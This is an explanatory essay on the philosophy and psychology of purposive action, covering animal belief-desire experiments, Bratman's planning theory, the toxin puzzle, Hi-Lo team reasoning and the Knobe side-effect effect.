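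Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to train such habits in human adults. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues found only one published success, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had trained for one day.

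de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, including two attempts to repeat this one, and all five failed to show that more training makes people less flexible. In one of them, 74 students avoided electric shocks to their wrists by pressing a left or right pedal when a signal appeared. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students so. The longer training didn't make them any more likely to go on pressing the useless pedal.

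People do have habits, such as flicking a light switch even during a power cut. But thirty-three trials is not much practice, and someone who has just been told that an electrode is off has good reason to think about what they are doing. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues found signs of habit in well-practised participants by making them respond within a fraction of a second. Still, the failures give us reason not to assume that whatever makes a rat's action habitual will do the same to a person's.

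### The retreating food cup

A hungry chick that runs to a food cup looks as purposeful as any rat. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 chicks, a few days old, in a narrow runway with a cup that moved when they did. For half of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If the cup is a distance d away and the chick walks a distance s towards it, the gap becomes

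d − s + 2s = d + s

If the chick walks away from the cup instead, the cup follows it, and the gap becomes

d + s − 2s = d − s

So to reach a cup 10 cm away, the chick had to walk 10 cm away from it. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could catch it by walking 20 cm towards it. In some runs only the cup moved, and in others everything the chick could see moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. The table gives the percentage of trials in which it succeeded.

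| | Cup moves twice as far as the chick | Cup moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup moves | 35% | 99% |
| Everything visible moves | 22% | 94% |

The chicks in the first column mostly chased the cup away, some so fast that they slipped and fell. When only the cup moved, they began learning to walk to a piece of shiny tape marking the meeting point, but then started turning round too early and got worse again. On the last day, when the cup stood still, every group succeeded in at least 96% of trials.

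One chick did cope when everything moved. It walked sideways with its head up until the tape was directly in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. Yet whenever it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

For Heyes and Dickinson, behaviour like this fails the belief test. If the chicks ran because they believed that running would get them to the food, a hundred trials should have changed that belief. Hershberger drew a different conclusion, following William Powers, who thought that animals act to reduce the gap between what they perceive and what they intend to perceive. On this view, a chick can choose which object to bring closer, but its legs then work automatically, and in the reversed runway they widen the gap, like a heating thermostat connected to an air conditioner. The chick may well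 want the food, but its running isn't based on a belief about what running does.

### The pigeon that couldn't leave the light alone

A pigeon will peck at a small light that regularly comes on before food, even if the food arrives whether or not it pecks. Experimenters can then introduce an omission schedule, in which the food follows the light only if the pigeon doesn't peck, so the pigeon gets the most food by never pecking at the light.

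Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that went through two full cycles of pecking and stopping in 40 trials. At first it pecked on every trial and got no food, so the light stopped signalling food and the pigeon lost interest in it. Once it stopped pecking, food followed the light again, so the light became attractive and the pecking resumed. Heyes and Dickinson say the cycle can often continue indefinitely.

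The timing of the pecks matters more than the lost meals. An animal that wrongly believed pecking brought food might peck for a while and then give up. But this pigeon started again because it had received food when it left the light alone. That food was evidence against the belief, so the belief can't explain why the pigeon resumed pecking. A learned connection between light and food explains it.

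In a farmyard, chicks can usually reach food by walking towards it, and pecking at things that go with food is a good way to get fed. Heyes and Dickinson explain that evolution fits behaviour to an animal's normal surroundings, so behaviour with no belief behind it will look rational there. To find out whether a belief is behind the behaviour, an experimenter has to create a situation in which the usual action has the wrong result.

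### Wages for pigeons

Economists have tested rats and pigeons in a different way. Kagel, Battalio and Green turned to laboratory animals because government data are poorly suited to testing theories about individual choice. An experimenter can give a pigeon food for pecking, reduce the amount it gets per peck, as in a wage cut, and see whether its choices remain consistent.

Suppose a pigeon pecks 6,000 times a session and earns a helping of food for every 50 pecks, or 120 helpings in all. The experimenter then gives it 60 free helpings but requires 100 pecks for each additional one.

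| Pecks | Helpings before | Helpings after |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 80 | 100 |
| 6,000 | 120 | 120 |
| 8,000 | 160 | 140 |

The pigeon can still have its old combination of work and food. If it now pecks 8,000 times for 140 helpings, it contradicts its earlier choice, because it turned down 160 helpings for the same work. A consistent pigeon must therefore peck 6,000 times or fewer. This is a revealed preference test like those economists apply to shoppers, with leisure as one of the goods.

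Four pigeons faced a wage cut like this in Kagel and Battalio's *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (1980), and all four chose as the theory requires. The pigeons in *Consumption-leisure tradeoffs in pigeons* (1987) also worked less after such cuts, with larger reductions at lower wages. In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues found that animals buy less of a good when its price rises, even when compensated for the lost income.

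The theory also failed in some cases. Kagel and Battalio report that pigeons' choices became unstable at the highest wage. One rat, choosing between root beer and Tom Collins mix, didn't return to its earlier consumption when the experimenters restored the original prices. When they sharply changed the relative prices of food and water, some hungry and thirsty rats left part of their income unspent and lost a lot of weight.

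The theory can succeed even if the animal doesn't believe that pecking produces food, since a habit might also weaken when each peck earns less. Kagel and Battalio said in 1980 that they knew of no attempt to distinguish animals that calculate the best choice from animals that only choose as if they did. In *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, Rachlin, Green and colleagues regard demand theory less as a psychological theory than as a definition of psychological utility, which a behaviourist about preference could accept.

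An animal can therefore choose consistently and still fail the belief–desire tests. Suppose two rats have pressed a lever the same number of times at every wage, so that one utility function fits both. An experimenter then makes them dislike the food, lets them taste it again, and returns them to the lever, which now delivers nothing. One rat slows down. The other presses as before and so fails the desire test, which could not have been predicted from its earlier choices.

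A rat could also pass both belief–desire tests but fail the economists' test. If its tastes changed from day to day, it might always press the correct lever for what it wanted even though no single utility function fit all its choices, as with the shopper who baked an apple pie one week and a pear tart the next.

But the working pigeons faced a different task from the pigeon with the light, so they may still have had some idea what pecking was for.

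### Are the tests fair?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to Heyes and Dickinson's proposal in 1995. They pointed out that nobody can test a belief in isolation. If an animal fails a test, we can always blame another assumption, such as what we thought it wanted. They also thought Heyes and Dickinson's tests took too little account of how animals evolved and live in the wild.

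Heyes and Dickinson agreed that no single experiment could be decisive, and gave their own example of a misleading one. Rats that have learned to work for sugar water when hungry may not change their behaviour when the experimenter makes them thirsty instead. This doesn't show that they have no desire for the sugar water, because their behaviour does change if they have already drunk it while thirsty. But Heyes and Dickinson think the greater danger is that people will never give up an intentional explanation. Sunflowers turn towards the sun and mimosa leaves fold when touched, and we could describe both as acting on beliefs and desires, so we need to specify what would count against such a description.

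Allen and Bekoff also suggested that the chicks might have had a reasonable belief. They reached the food in roughly 30% of trials, perhaps often enough to keep them believing that approaching it worked. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the pigeon's cycle. If occasional success had sustained the pigeon's belief that pecking worked, food that came without pecking should not have made the bird start pecking again. This is convincing for the pigeon, but less so for the chicks, whose few successes may have taught them very little. The chicks were also very young, and Hershberger allowed that they might eventually have adapted.

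Another objection is that a mental state can be about something without producing an action that makes sense given that state. A predator may have a "search image" of its prey, and a bee a "cognitive map" of its surroundings, even if neither animal passes the tests. Heyes and Dickinson reply by asking how we could know that the map is about anything *for the bee* unless it guides behaviour that would be rational if the map were correct.

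Allen's point seems right about intentionality in the sense of aboutness, which an animal could have without doing anything on purpose, but it doesn't show that the bee's flight is an intentional action. In a later paper in *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) argues that scientists shouldn't settle on a definition before comparing many kinds of animal and machine. Chemists started from gold's colour, density and hardness, and revised their idea of it as they learned about atoms. The belief and desire tests can still be useful on this approach, as long as nobody treats them as definitive.

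### Purposes without reasons

A rat can pass both tests without thinking about why it should press the lever. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill argues that philosophers have been wrong to look for a single account that covers both rats and people.

Some actions happen because they are a sensible way to get what the agent wants, although the agent isn't aware of any reason for them. Butterfill's human example is running for a bus. You may not be able to say whether you ran to reach it before it left or to get the driver to see you and wait, because all you felt was dismay at the thought of missing it. Other actions happen partly because the agent sees a reason for them *as* a reason, and could use it to justify what she did. For example, Ruth opened the window because she saw that this would let the smoke out.

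Butterfill uses the rat to show that unreflective actions can be purposive. In his simplified version of the experiment, a rat that has become averse to sugar water still presses a lever vigorously to get it, then stops once some has arrived and it has discovered its aversion. He argues that if associations explained the behaviour, the rat would press less from the start, since it associates the lever with something it now dislikes. It makes more sense to say that the rat still wanted the sugar water because it didn't yet know the sugar water would disgust it.

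But we would also expect vigorous pressing from a habit, which doesn't depend on the food's value, and a habit could weaken once pressing began to produce something nasty. Better evidence of a purpose is that tasting the sugar *away from the lever* reduces later pressing, even when the lever delivers nothing. A purpose doesn't rule out associations, though. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associations between actions, outcomes and their current value can explain what everyday psychology explains with beliefs and desires.

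To show that some human actions need the more demanding account, Butterfill imagines Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger Ayesha although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. An account based only on what normally makes such an action succeed can't explain why Tom is being irrational, because it leaves out his own view that he shouldn't overtake. The example is less persuasive than the one about the rat, since Tom might half believe that this will impress her, or just like driving fast.

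Davidson would also have denied that an experiment with a lever could show that a rat acts intentionally in his sense, because he thought that a creature needs the concept of belief to have beliefs, and needs language to have that concept. Steward (2009) replies in *Animal Agency* that an animal can be an agent even if it has nothing we should strictly call a belief. She points out that children seem to understand goals before they understand beliefs. In one experiment, one-year-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. Once the obstacle was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across, which suggests that they expected it to take the easier route.

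## The toxin puzzle and the Hi-Lo game: what intentions add

A rat can press a lever on purpose without having decided to beforehand, but people often make decisions days ahead, as when Ruth decides on Monday to see the dentist on Friday. Expected utility theory describes an agent only by her probabilities and utilities, which correspond at best to beliefs and desires. This description may be complete if intentions are made of beliefs and desires, but Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that they are a separate kind of mental state. If he is right, an agent could have every belief and desire in the model without intending anything.

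### Making up one's mind

According to Bratman's planning theory, Ruth's intention settles the matter. She could want to see the dentist more than she wants to do anything else and still be undecided on Friday afternoon, but once she intends to go, she will go unless something changes. Her intention also resists reconsideration, so when a friend suggests a film on Friday, she doesn't weigh her options again. And it prompts her to reason about means, such as which bus to catch and what to tell her boss.

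The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists the benefits Bratman sees in this. Ruth can decide while she is calm, take on projects with many steps, and let other people rely on what she will do.

Intentions, unlike desires, must also be consistent with one another. Bratman says that he could reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he can't do both. It would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both.

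Bratman uses this requirement to argue that we can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target that is hard to hit, and the machines shut down if he is about to hit both. Suppose each hand has an independent 30% chance of success. If he plays one game, he has a 30% chance of hitting a target, but if he plays both, he has a 42% chance of hitting exactly one. A maximiser would therefore play both, and so does he. Suppose he hits the first target through skill, as he was trying to, and so hits it intentionally. If that means he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying equally hard for both. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't carry out together, which the requirement rules out, even though his strategy was sensible. Bratman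 concludes that he didn't intend to hit either target, although he hit one intentionally.

Hugh McCann replied that the player does intend to hit both. On this view, we should usually keep our intentions consistent, but we may make an exception when trying for two incompatible things is to our advantage.

### Can beliefs and desires do the same work?

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, thinks that human intentions are desires combined with suitable beliefs. On his account, it is enough for Ruth to intend to see the dentist that:

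- she wants to see the dentist;
- she believes that Friday at three will come, and that walking into the surgery then would make it more likely that she is seen;
- if she believed that it was Friday at three, this desire and belief would start her walking in, without any further reasoning.

According to Sinhababu, how strongly a desire moves an agent to act depends on the desire's strength multiplied by how much she thinks the action would raise the chance of satisfying it. This is close to expected utility. So if Sinhababu is right, and mentalists are right that the model's numbers measure real beliefs and desires, a human maximiser already has what she needs to form intentions. Sinhababu accepts that aliens or artificial intelligences might have intentions made of something other than beliefs and desires.

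Sinhababu has an answer for each feature Bratman describes. Ruth reasons about buses because desires direct our attention to whatever might satisfy them. She believes she'll be at the dentist's on Friday, so she doesn't plan to see a film then, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then. He thinks her failure to reconsider needs no special explanation, since we don't usually reconsider our beliefs either unless something prompts us.

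Sinhababu also thinks his account better explains why people sometimes abandon their intentions. In one example, Susie has decided to leave Robert, who steals her money to buy cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are. When he pleads, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. Sinhababu explains that seeing something we want strengthens our desire for it much more than knowing about it does. Bratman allows that people abandon intentions, but his theory doesn't predict which ones they will abandon.

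### Two equally good roads

Ruth can drive to her sister's by the coast road or the inland road, which are equally good. In a model of her choice, both roads have the same expected utility, so she maximises whichever she takes. Suppose she decides on the coast road and tells a friend in a village on the way that she'll pick him up at noon. He can now plan his morning, and she has a new reason to take the coast road, although she had to choose it when it was no better than the inland road.

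This caused trouble for Davidson, who came to think that an intention is a judgement that an action is desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman argued that if Ruth has to judge the coast road better than the inland one, she can't choose it. If she only has to judge it at least as good, she makes the same judgement about the inland road, and so intends to take both.

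Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are enough to explain her choice could say that she briefly wants one road slightly more, perhaps because she catches sight of the sea. People may often choose this way, but a brief desire doesn't explain why she should keep to the coast road a minute later, when the inland road seems slightly more attractive.

van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, add intentions to a standard model of decisions. They draw a decision as a tree, with branches for the agent's choices and for chance events, and a payoff at the end of each path. They then give the agent a set of outcomes that she intends and a set of plans that she intends to carry out. Her intentions must be consistent, and her plans must guarantee an outcome that she intends. She can therefore intend to buy a lottery ticket but not to win the lottery.

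In this model, intentions add very little for an ideal agent, who can work out everything in advance without effort. Van Hees and Roy recall Leonard Savage's remark that such a person has "only one decision to make in his whole life", which is how to live. Her intentions are the complete plan she has chosen. Van Hees and Roy also require that she never adopt a plan while rejecting one with a higher expected payoff, so her intentions can't lead her to a worse result. They only break ties, as when Ruth settles on the coast road.

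Real people use intentions for more than breaking ties. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, asked 50 students to steer a hungry figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that the figure would occasionally drift off course. In the last round, the experimenters waited until a student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed the figure back so that the other restaurant was closer. Although it took more steps, 35 students still went to the restaurant they had first headed for, compared with none of 50 simulated maximisers. In another experiment, people choosing between two equally short paths preferred the one that led to only one restaurant over the one that kept both within reach.

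These students had clearly settled on a restaurant, but the experiment doesn't show what settling consists of. The simulated maximisers could recalculate at every step without effort, whereas a person may reasonably think that saving a few steps isn't worth the effort of recalculating. Bratman argues that we have intentions partly because they save effort. Sinhababu could say that the students wanted their chosen restaurant more once they were paying attention to it.

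### A million dollars for an intention

In all these cases, the point of forming an intention is to carry it out. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer that rewards only the intention. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. Once you have been paid, you may change your mind about drinking the toxin and still keep the money.

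Let the money be worth 100 units of utility and the day's illness cost 1.

| | Drink tomorrow | Don't drink tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | 99 | 100 |
| Didn't intend to drink at midnight | −1 | 0 |

By tomorrow afternoon the scan will be over, and whichever row of the table you are in, drinking will leave you 1 unit worse off. If you are a maximiser, you won't drink, and if you know you are a maximiser, you know tonight that you won't. You would do best by intending to drink and then not drinking, but if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. So you seem bound to end up with 0, even though you would happily have been ill for a day to earn a million dollars.

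Kavka's contract forbids you to get around the problem by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, promising someone else that you will, or having a hypnotist implant the intention. If an intention were only an order that we give ourselves, you could form one by gritting your teeth at midnight and muttering "I will drink that toxin". Kavka concludes instead that intentions are dispositions to act which depend on our reasons for acting. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. Similarly, a large reward for believing that the earth is flat might make you wish you believed it, but wouldn't be evidence that it is true.

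Most discussions of the toxin puzzle are about whether it would be rational to intend to drink. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, points out that the puzzle also raises questions about intending itself, including whether you could form the intention at all.

Bratman and Sinhababu can both explain the difficulty. In Bratman's terms, you would have to settle on something you already expect to reject. On Sinhababu's account, you don't believe that drinking tomorrow would get you anything you want, so you have no desire that would move you to drink. In a similar example from Sinhababu, Andy is drinking whiskey at a party, and his friends offer him a hundred dollars to drink it *in order to* reduce the amount of drinkable liquid in town. He can drink the whiskey, but he can't drink it for that reason, because he doesn't care how much liquid there is in town.

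### Should you drink it?

Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could win the million, drink the toxin and end up with 99. A maximiser does worse than this by her own standards, which is odd, and some philosophers conclude that the usual account of maximising is wrong.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with two farmers. One will harvest next week and the other a week later, and each would gain if they did both harvests together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once her neighbour has helped her, she has nothing to gain by helping him. He is a good judge of sincerity and can see this, so he doesn't help her, and they each harvest alone.

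Gauthier thinks the first farmer is deliberating in the wrong way. He proposes judging a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, counting both what it leads her to do and what it makes possible. A farmer who keeps her word even when doing so is to her disadvantage can give a sincere assurance, and so get help. He suggests she should keep an assurance if she still expects keeping it to leave her better off than if she had never given it. Someone who carelessly promises to meet a friend, and then remembers that she needs the time to prepare for an interview, may break her promise. But someone who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100, if it is worth that much to her. By this test you should drink the toxin, because 99 is better than the 0 you would have had without the intention.

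Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion with his idea of resolute choice. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do later and makes only plans she expects to follow, so she turns down the billionaire's offer. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that works out best as a whole, and later acts on it because it was her plan. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), McClennen complains that the standard theory doesn't let people treat a rule as a real constraint on their choices, and so leaves them with a second-best result.

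One objection is that Gauthier has only shown that it is beneficial to be someone who would drink. *On the Rationalist* argues that he hasn't ruled out "rational irrationality", in which it is rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. It also denies that an intention is a promise to yourself that you are obliged to keep. Gauthier admits that there is no contradiction in saying that a rational person should sometimes make herself irrational, but he thinks an account of reasoning is better if it doesn't defeat its own purpose. However, drinking still gains you nothing by the time you do it, and it's hard to see how the usefulness of a disposition could change that.

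Derek Parfit pressed the objection with an example. Suppose you have made yourself disposed to ignore threats, because people will then seldom threaten you. One day somebody threatens to kill himself and you unless you do as he says, and you know that he means it. Parfit (2001) reports that Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat. Gauthier later held that we should act on a disposition only while we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. This answers Parfit's example but not the toxin puzzle, because the person who drinks the toxin still has the million.

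Resolute choice also seems to leave the agent with too little to do when the time comes to act. MIT OpenCourseWare philosophy course notes (2009) compare her to a machine locked into its plan.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, asks how the toxin puzzle differs from ordinary temptation. Suppose someone plans to watch one episode of a television series in her coffee break, but wants to watch another when it ends. Her preference has shifted temporarily. In the toxin puzzle, you would rather not drink the toxin, both when you consider it tonight and when the time comes tomorrow.

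On Bratman's own solution, it is rational to stick to a plan against your present preference if, at the end, you would be glad you had stuck to it and would regret having given up. The viewer passes this test, since she will be glad she got back to work. Drinking the toxin fails it, because you would end up rich and ill when you could have been rich and well. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, asks why we should assume that an agent's present ranking of her present options always decides what it is rational for her to do. If it doesn't, the viewer's intention can do more than break ties, and can lead her to switch off the television even when she would rather keep watching.

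van Hees and Roy locate the conflict precisely. Their original model has no room for the puzzle, because the agent arrives with her intentions already formed. They therefore make forming an intention a move in the tree, like drinking or not drinking. They also require that an agent who plans to form the intention to do something also plans to do it. This rules out "form the intention, then don't drink". But that plan has the highest payoff, so the agent can't accept the billionaire's offer without breaking either this requirement or the requirement to maximise. Gauthier would say that nobody can choose the forbidden plan, so you do well enough if you choose the best of the others. Van Hees and Roy prove that the conflict isn't peculiar to toxins. Whenever an agent can form an intention to do one thing and later do another instead, some set of payoffs will produce it.

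Their one other change is to let the payoff at the end of a path depend on the agent's plan as well as her actions, since a court, for example, may punish the same act more severely if she intended the harm.

### High or Low

The toxin puzzle is hard for a maximiser because she can foresee her own choice, while the Hi-Lo game is hard because two maximisers may be unable to foresee each other's. Ruth and her friend Sam are in separate rooms, and each has to choose High or Low. The table gives their payoffs, with Ruth's first.

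| | Sam chooses High | Sam chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ruth chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone thinks that they should obviously both choose High, but it is surprisingly difficult to derive this from the assumption that each of them maximises. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. If Sam is going to choose Low, then Ruth does best to choose Low as well. Let q be the probability, in her view, that he will choose High. Her expected payoffs are

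High: 2q

Low: 1 − q

High is better only if q is more than ⅓, so she has to work out how likely Sam is to choose High. He is a maximiser too, so he'll choose High if he thinks she is likely enough to do so, and that depends on what he thinks she expects of him. However far she follows this reasoning, she learns only that she should choose High if he will. Sugden (1991) reports that some economists take rationality to be nothing more than consistency, a standard that two people would meet if they always chose Low and always expected each other to.

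Caring about each other wouldn't help Ruth and Sam. If each wanted to maximise the sum of their payoffs, the 2s in the table would become 4s and the 1s would become 2s, and they would have the same problem.

### What should we do?

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach both concluded that people solve the game by team reasoning. Ruth asks "what should *we* do?" instead of "what should I do, given what he will probably do?". She compares the four combinations, sees that both choosing High is best for the two of them, and does her part. She can rank the combinations without predicting Sam's choice. Team reasoning can also recommend something that individual reasoning rules out. If the two ice-cream sellers reasoned as a team, they would both charge the high price, although each could earn more by undercutting.

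Bacharach thought that whether people reason this way depends on how they see the situation. He argued that a game like Hi-Lo, in which their interests coincide, encourages them to think of themselves as "we". Sugden put more weight on assurance. He thought that Ruth has good reason to do her part only if she can be confident that Sam will reason the same way.

A critic might reply that if Ruth is confident of that, she already believes that q is more than ⅓, so she will choose High by ordinary maximising. This is true, but she is confident about Sam only because she thinks that *he* is reasoning as a member of a team, so the explanation still needs somebody to reason that way, or at least to be thought to.

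Others have tried to do without teams. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten suggested in 1988 that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other, a principle known as payoff dominance. This gives the right answer, but it doesn't explain why an individual maximiser should follow the principle. She gains by following it only if the other player does too, and whether the other player will do so is what she was trying to find out.

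Limited reasoning is a more promising alternative. Suppose Ruth doesn't think hard about Sam and assumes he is equally likely to choose either option. High then gives her an expected payoff of 1 and Low gives her 0.5, so she chooses High. If Sam thinks one step further and expects her to reason like this, he chooses High as well, and so does anyone who thinks further still. So people may succeed at Hi-Lo because they don't treat each other as perfectly rational. This would explain their choices, but it wouldn't help two players who knew they were both perfect reasoners.

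We can tell the explanations apart with a slightly different game. Two people each choose one of four buttons and are paid only if they choose the same one. Three buttons pay each person £10 and the fourth pays each person £9. The buttons appear in a different order on each person's screen, so nothing distinguishes the £10 buttons from one another. Someone who assumes her partner will choose at random should pick a £10 button, which is worth £2.50 on average, compared with £2.25 for the £9 button. A team reasoner sees that if she and her partner both choose a £10 button, they will match only a third of the time and win £3.33 each on average. The £9 button is the only one they can both be sure of finding, so she chooses that.

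Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden compared the two theories in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). One of their experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported limited reasoning. They concluded that people reason differently in different settings. Choosing High in the original game is poor evidence of team reasoning, because both theories predict it.

### Sharing an intention

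Natalie Gold and Sugden argued in 2007 that team reasoning explains what it is for people to share an intention. If Ruth chooses High as her part of what she and Sam should do together, that reasoning makes her intention collective. The intention is still in Ruth's own head, so Gold and Sugden don't need to suppose that the pair has a mind of its own.

In the essays collected in *Faces of Intention*, Bratman extends his planning theory to shared intentions, which he builds out of ordinary ones. Suppose Ruth and Sam are going to paint a house together. On his account, each of them intends that *they* paint it, and intends this to come about partly through the other's intention. Their more detailed plans must also be compatible, or they must be willing to make them so. If Ruth meant to paint the house red and Sam secretly meant to cover her work in blue, they wouldn't share an intention in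 Bratman's sense. All this must also be out in the open between them.

Gold and Sugden object that people can meet conditions like these when they are merely in equilibrium. Suppose Ruth and Sam have fallen into the habit of choosing Low. Each intends to choose Low because the other does, each wants their choices to match, and they both know all this. Yet they don't seem to be doing anything together. Bratman can answer that neither needs to intend that *they* choose Low, since each may take the other's choice as given and fit in with it.

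Hi-Lo raises a harder question for Bratman's account, which is whether Ruth can intend that they both choose High. David Velleman pointed out that an intention settles a matter, and Ruth can't settle what Sam will do. Van Hees and Roy's model also implies that she can't intend it, just as she can't intend to win the lottery, because no plan of hers can guarantee the outcome. Bratman replied to Velleman that we can intend something that depends on another person if we can reliably predict that he will do his part. Ruth can easily do this in the house example, because she can talk to Sam, but in Hi-Lo the reply assumes a prediction that she was unable to make. So Bratman may well be right about what it is to share an intention, but team reasoning offers an account of how people could come to share one without talking.

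Roy later extended his work to games in his 2008 thesis, *Thinking before Acting*, showing that players in Hi-Lo will coordinate on High if their intentions fit their preferences and they know enough about each other's intentions. The result depends heavily on the second condition, but a single message could satisfy it. If Ruth calls through the wall that she is going to choose High, Sam has every reason to believe her and choose High too, and she then has every reason to do as she said. The first farmer can't reassure her neighbour so easily, because once he has helped her, she does better by breaking her word.

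## The profit-seeking chairman: which effects are intended

Ruth intends to drive to her sister's to see her. She knows the drive will wear down her tyres, but it would be odd to say she intends that. People seem to judge differently when a side effect that somebody expected is bad.

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company. In the first, the vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The second story was the same except that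 "help" replaced "harm", and only 23% of its readers said he had helped the environment intentionally.

### The same objective in both stories

The chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both stories, and so is his objective function. Suppose the programme adds £10 million to profits, and let e stand for its effect on the environment, −4 in the first story and +4 in the second. We can write his objective as

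U = extra profit in £ millions + w × e

where w is the weight he gives to the environment. He says he doesn't care about it at all, so w = 0 and the programme scores 10 in both stories. He approves it for the same reason each time. Yet most people call the harm intentional and the help unintentional, so they can't be basing their answers on his objective function alone.

### Ends, means and side effects

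Profit is the chairman's end. A means is something an agent brings about to achieve an end. For example, the chairman might cut prices to win customers. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe defines a side effect as something the agent knows her action will bring about, but which is not her purpose in acting.

Pollution could be a means or a side effect. Suppose a second chairman's company runs a fish farm. His programme also brings in £10 million, but £4 million of this comes from customers of a rival farm downstream, where the pollution kills the fish. He doesn't care about the river for its own sake, so his objective function is also just profit. Suppose each chairman is then offered a clean version of his programme that costs the same.

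| | Profit from the dirty programme | Profit from the clean programme |
|---|---|---|
| Knobe's chairman | £10m | £10m |
| The fish farmer | £10m | £6m |

Knobe's chairman doesn't mind whether he gets the clean version or the dirty one, although he would choose the dirty one if it were a pound cheaper. The fish farmer wants the dirty one, because he would lose £4 million without the pollution. If no clean version is available, the two men make the same choice for the same objective. The mouse that rang a bell whenever it reached the cheese raised a similar problem, since its success didn't show whether it cared about the bell.

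Bratman suggests three ways to tell what somebody intends. A person who intends something has to work out how to do it, rules out plans that would conflict with it, and tracks her progress, adjusting her efforts as needed. The fish farmer intends to pollute the river by these tests. He has to work out how much waste it will take, he can't accept an offer to clean the river for free, and if the current carries the waste past his rival's farm, he will move the pipe. Knobe's chairman does none of this, and if the environment somehow escaped harm, he wouldn't do anything about it.

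Bratman's own example, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes, is about two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber bombs a school because killing the children will weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. According to the principle of double effect, the second mission may be permissible even if the first isn't, although both kill the children and weaken the enemy equally. Bratman is more interested in the pilots' psychology, which doesn't depend on whether the principle is right. If the enemy moved the children, Terror Bomber would have to find a new target, while Strategic Bomber could still bomb the plant.

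So Knobe's chairman doesn't intend to harm the environment. The 82% may still be right, because they were asked whether he harmed it *intentionally*, and Bratman's example of the two video games suggests that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Bratman also describes a runner who knows that a marathon will wear down his shoes. The runner doesn't intend to wear them down and isn't looking for ways to do so. But if the shoes are a family heirloom and he thinks about the damage as he runs, Bratman would say that he wears them down intentionally. Bratman suggests that our interest in holding people responsible can affect which actions we call intentional without affecting what we think is going on in their minds. Alfred Mele had argued that nobody brings about a side effect intentionally, but withdrew this view in response to Knobe's paper.

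### How general the effect is

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 other people and a story about a lieutenant who sends his soldiers up a hill, caring only about capturing it. When the order put the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had done this intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, only 30% said so.

Much larger studies have since confirmed the result. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave the chairman story to 2,295 people from a random sample of German households. Of those who read about harm, 90.5% called it intentional, compared with 7.5% of those who read about help. The gap is larger than in nearly all earlier studies.

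After controlling for other characteristics, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the gap was about 11 percentage points wider among people in managerial jobs than among others, and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among natives. It was about 5 points wider among women than among men, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. They looked at many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat these results as hypotheses for other studies to check. Managers didn't blame the chairman any more than other people did, so greater disapproval doesn't seem to explain why they were more likely to call the harm intentional.

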